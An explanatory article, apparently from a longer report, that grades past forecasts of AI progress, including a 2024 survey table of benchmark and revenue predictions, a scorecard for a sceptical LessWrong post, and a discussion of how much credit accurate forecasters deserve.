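Other forecasts of fast progress are close to their deadlines. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong.

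Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that this prediction will have clearly failed by mid-2027. But it forecasts that by early 2027 AI will succeed more often than not at engineering tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents were still completing fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, so even this more modest forecast may be too fast.

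### When worried people forecast one year ahead

In one survey, the same people made both kinds of error. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI a year later. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the group expected advanced AI unusually soon. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

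| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
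| Americans calling advancing technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly due to timing. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who had already answered gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 exceeded before the end of 2024. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

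Even this group, which expected faster progress than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half. An outdated starting figure explains some of that error, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She noted that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating test scores and overestimating practical use. The forecasters also expected the public to become concerned about technology much faster than it did.

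The forecasters' record on danger was mixed. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to someone with only basic training. Some also thought the company would avoid reporting a higher risk, and the same assumption led others to guess too low on Cybench.

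The respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected them by then, but chance could easily explain the difference. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about when AI will transform the world, because some think the scores are little help in predicting that.

### A sceptic's claims after twenty months

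Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case*, posted on LessWrong in March 2025, set out a sceptical view in enough detail to check. Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI, and that the models mostly solve problems close to those in their training data.

| Claim in March 2025 | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Competing views will lose their plausibility by the end of 2025 | Several forecasters shortened their timelines in 2026 | Wrong |
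| Models up to GPT-6 will bring subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week | Wrong, if the names are taken at face value |
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | The best score was then 40.7%, and Tier 4 fell in September 2026 | Too fast |
| Longer reasoning will probably not lead to AI solving mathematics | AI has produced hundreds of new mathematical results | Looking wrong |
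| Reports of AI innovating on its own will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Computers and mathematicians have confirmed major AI proofs, but reviewers rejected papers from AI agents on open-ended research | Wrong in mathematics |
| Agents will remain poor at keeping to a complicated task | METR's time horizon rose from about two hours to a work week in 15 months | Wrong on tasks that a computer can check |
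| Gains from reinforcement learning will not spread far beyond tasks that are easy to check | METR and Epoch AI find that models do worse on judgement and open-ended work | Holding up best |
| Current methods will not produce AGI or broadly capable agents by the 2030s | The deadline has not arrived | Open |

A central claim of the argument was that gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success, would not spread in any meaningful way. Kapoor and Narayanan now describe a similar divide between tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not. But recent models meet about 65% of Epoch AI's standards for its own staff's work. Whether that counts as meaningful depends on how well the models would have done without reinforcement learning, which nobody outside the companies can easily measure.

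Some of the other verdicts need qualifying too. The prediction about GPT-6 referred to a model trained with about 10,000 times some earlier amount of computing power, and readers can't tell from a product's name how much its maker used. Ruthenis also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, the consequences would be hard to estimate and might invalidate the other predictions. AI has not solved mathematics, but it has come far enough to make that exception important. Ruthenis was sensible to state it in advance, because readers then knew which evidence should make them distrust the rest of the argument.

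*A Bear Case* uses "I expect" instead of a probability for most of its predictions, so those predictions can't be scored. "I expect" could mean 55% or 95%, and if the event doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.30 in the first case and 0.90 in the second.

Ruthenis doubted language models but was still worried about AI. Ruthenis guessed in the post that someone would find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default everyone would die within a year of that. The errors in the table concerned the pace of existing methods, and correcting them would shorten the time Ruthenis expected to have without reducing the reason for worry.

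### How much credit a good record earns

The more concerned group in the 2022 tournament forecast AI progress more accurately. How much this should change a reader's trust in the two groups depends on how much independent evidence the four results provide.

If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 0.2%, and the superforecasters' to about 0.003%. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But much of the progress came from the same improvement in language models, so the results were closer to one surprise than to four. Any one result alone favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1, and the sensible figure for all four is probably nearer to that than to 65 to 1.

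The advantage disappears across all 38 resolved questions, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of any long-run risk. Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the more accurate group did.

Benchmarks also tend to favour people who expect fast progress. Researchers usually build them from tasks that current systems fail, so scores start low and have far more room to rise than fall. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Someone who always predicted that AI would soon master the latest test would often have been right in recent years, even without knowing anything about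 AI.

Famous failed predictions are a biased sample for a different reason. People remember Simon and Hinton because they were eminent and wrong, and few remember a correct prediction that seemed dull by the time it came true. If a thousand experts each made a prediction and 95% of them were right, a critic could still cite fifty failures.

Changed forecasts are even weaker evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. This suggests the researchers thought their earlier forecasts were too late, but it doesn't show that 2047 is right. Sarma and colleagues say the field still has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities to trust.

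Even a perfect record of predicting AI's results on tests and in mathematics competitions would be little evidence that a forecaster is right about the risk of catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe so far hardly favours either side, because both expected to reach 2026 safely. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the median concerned participant ended with a 20% estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If that risk were spread evenly over the 77 years, the chance of a catastrophe in the first three would be less than 1%.

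More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, and the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.
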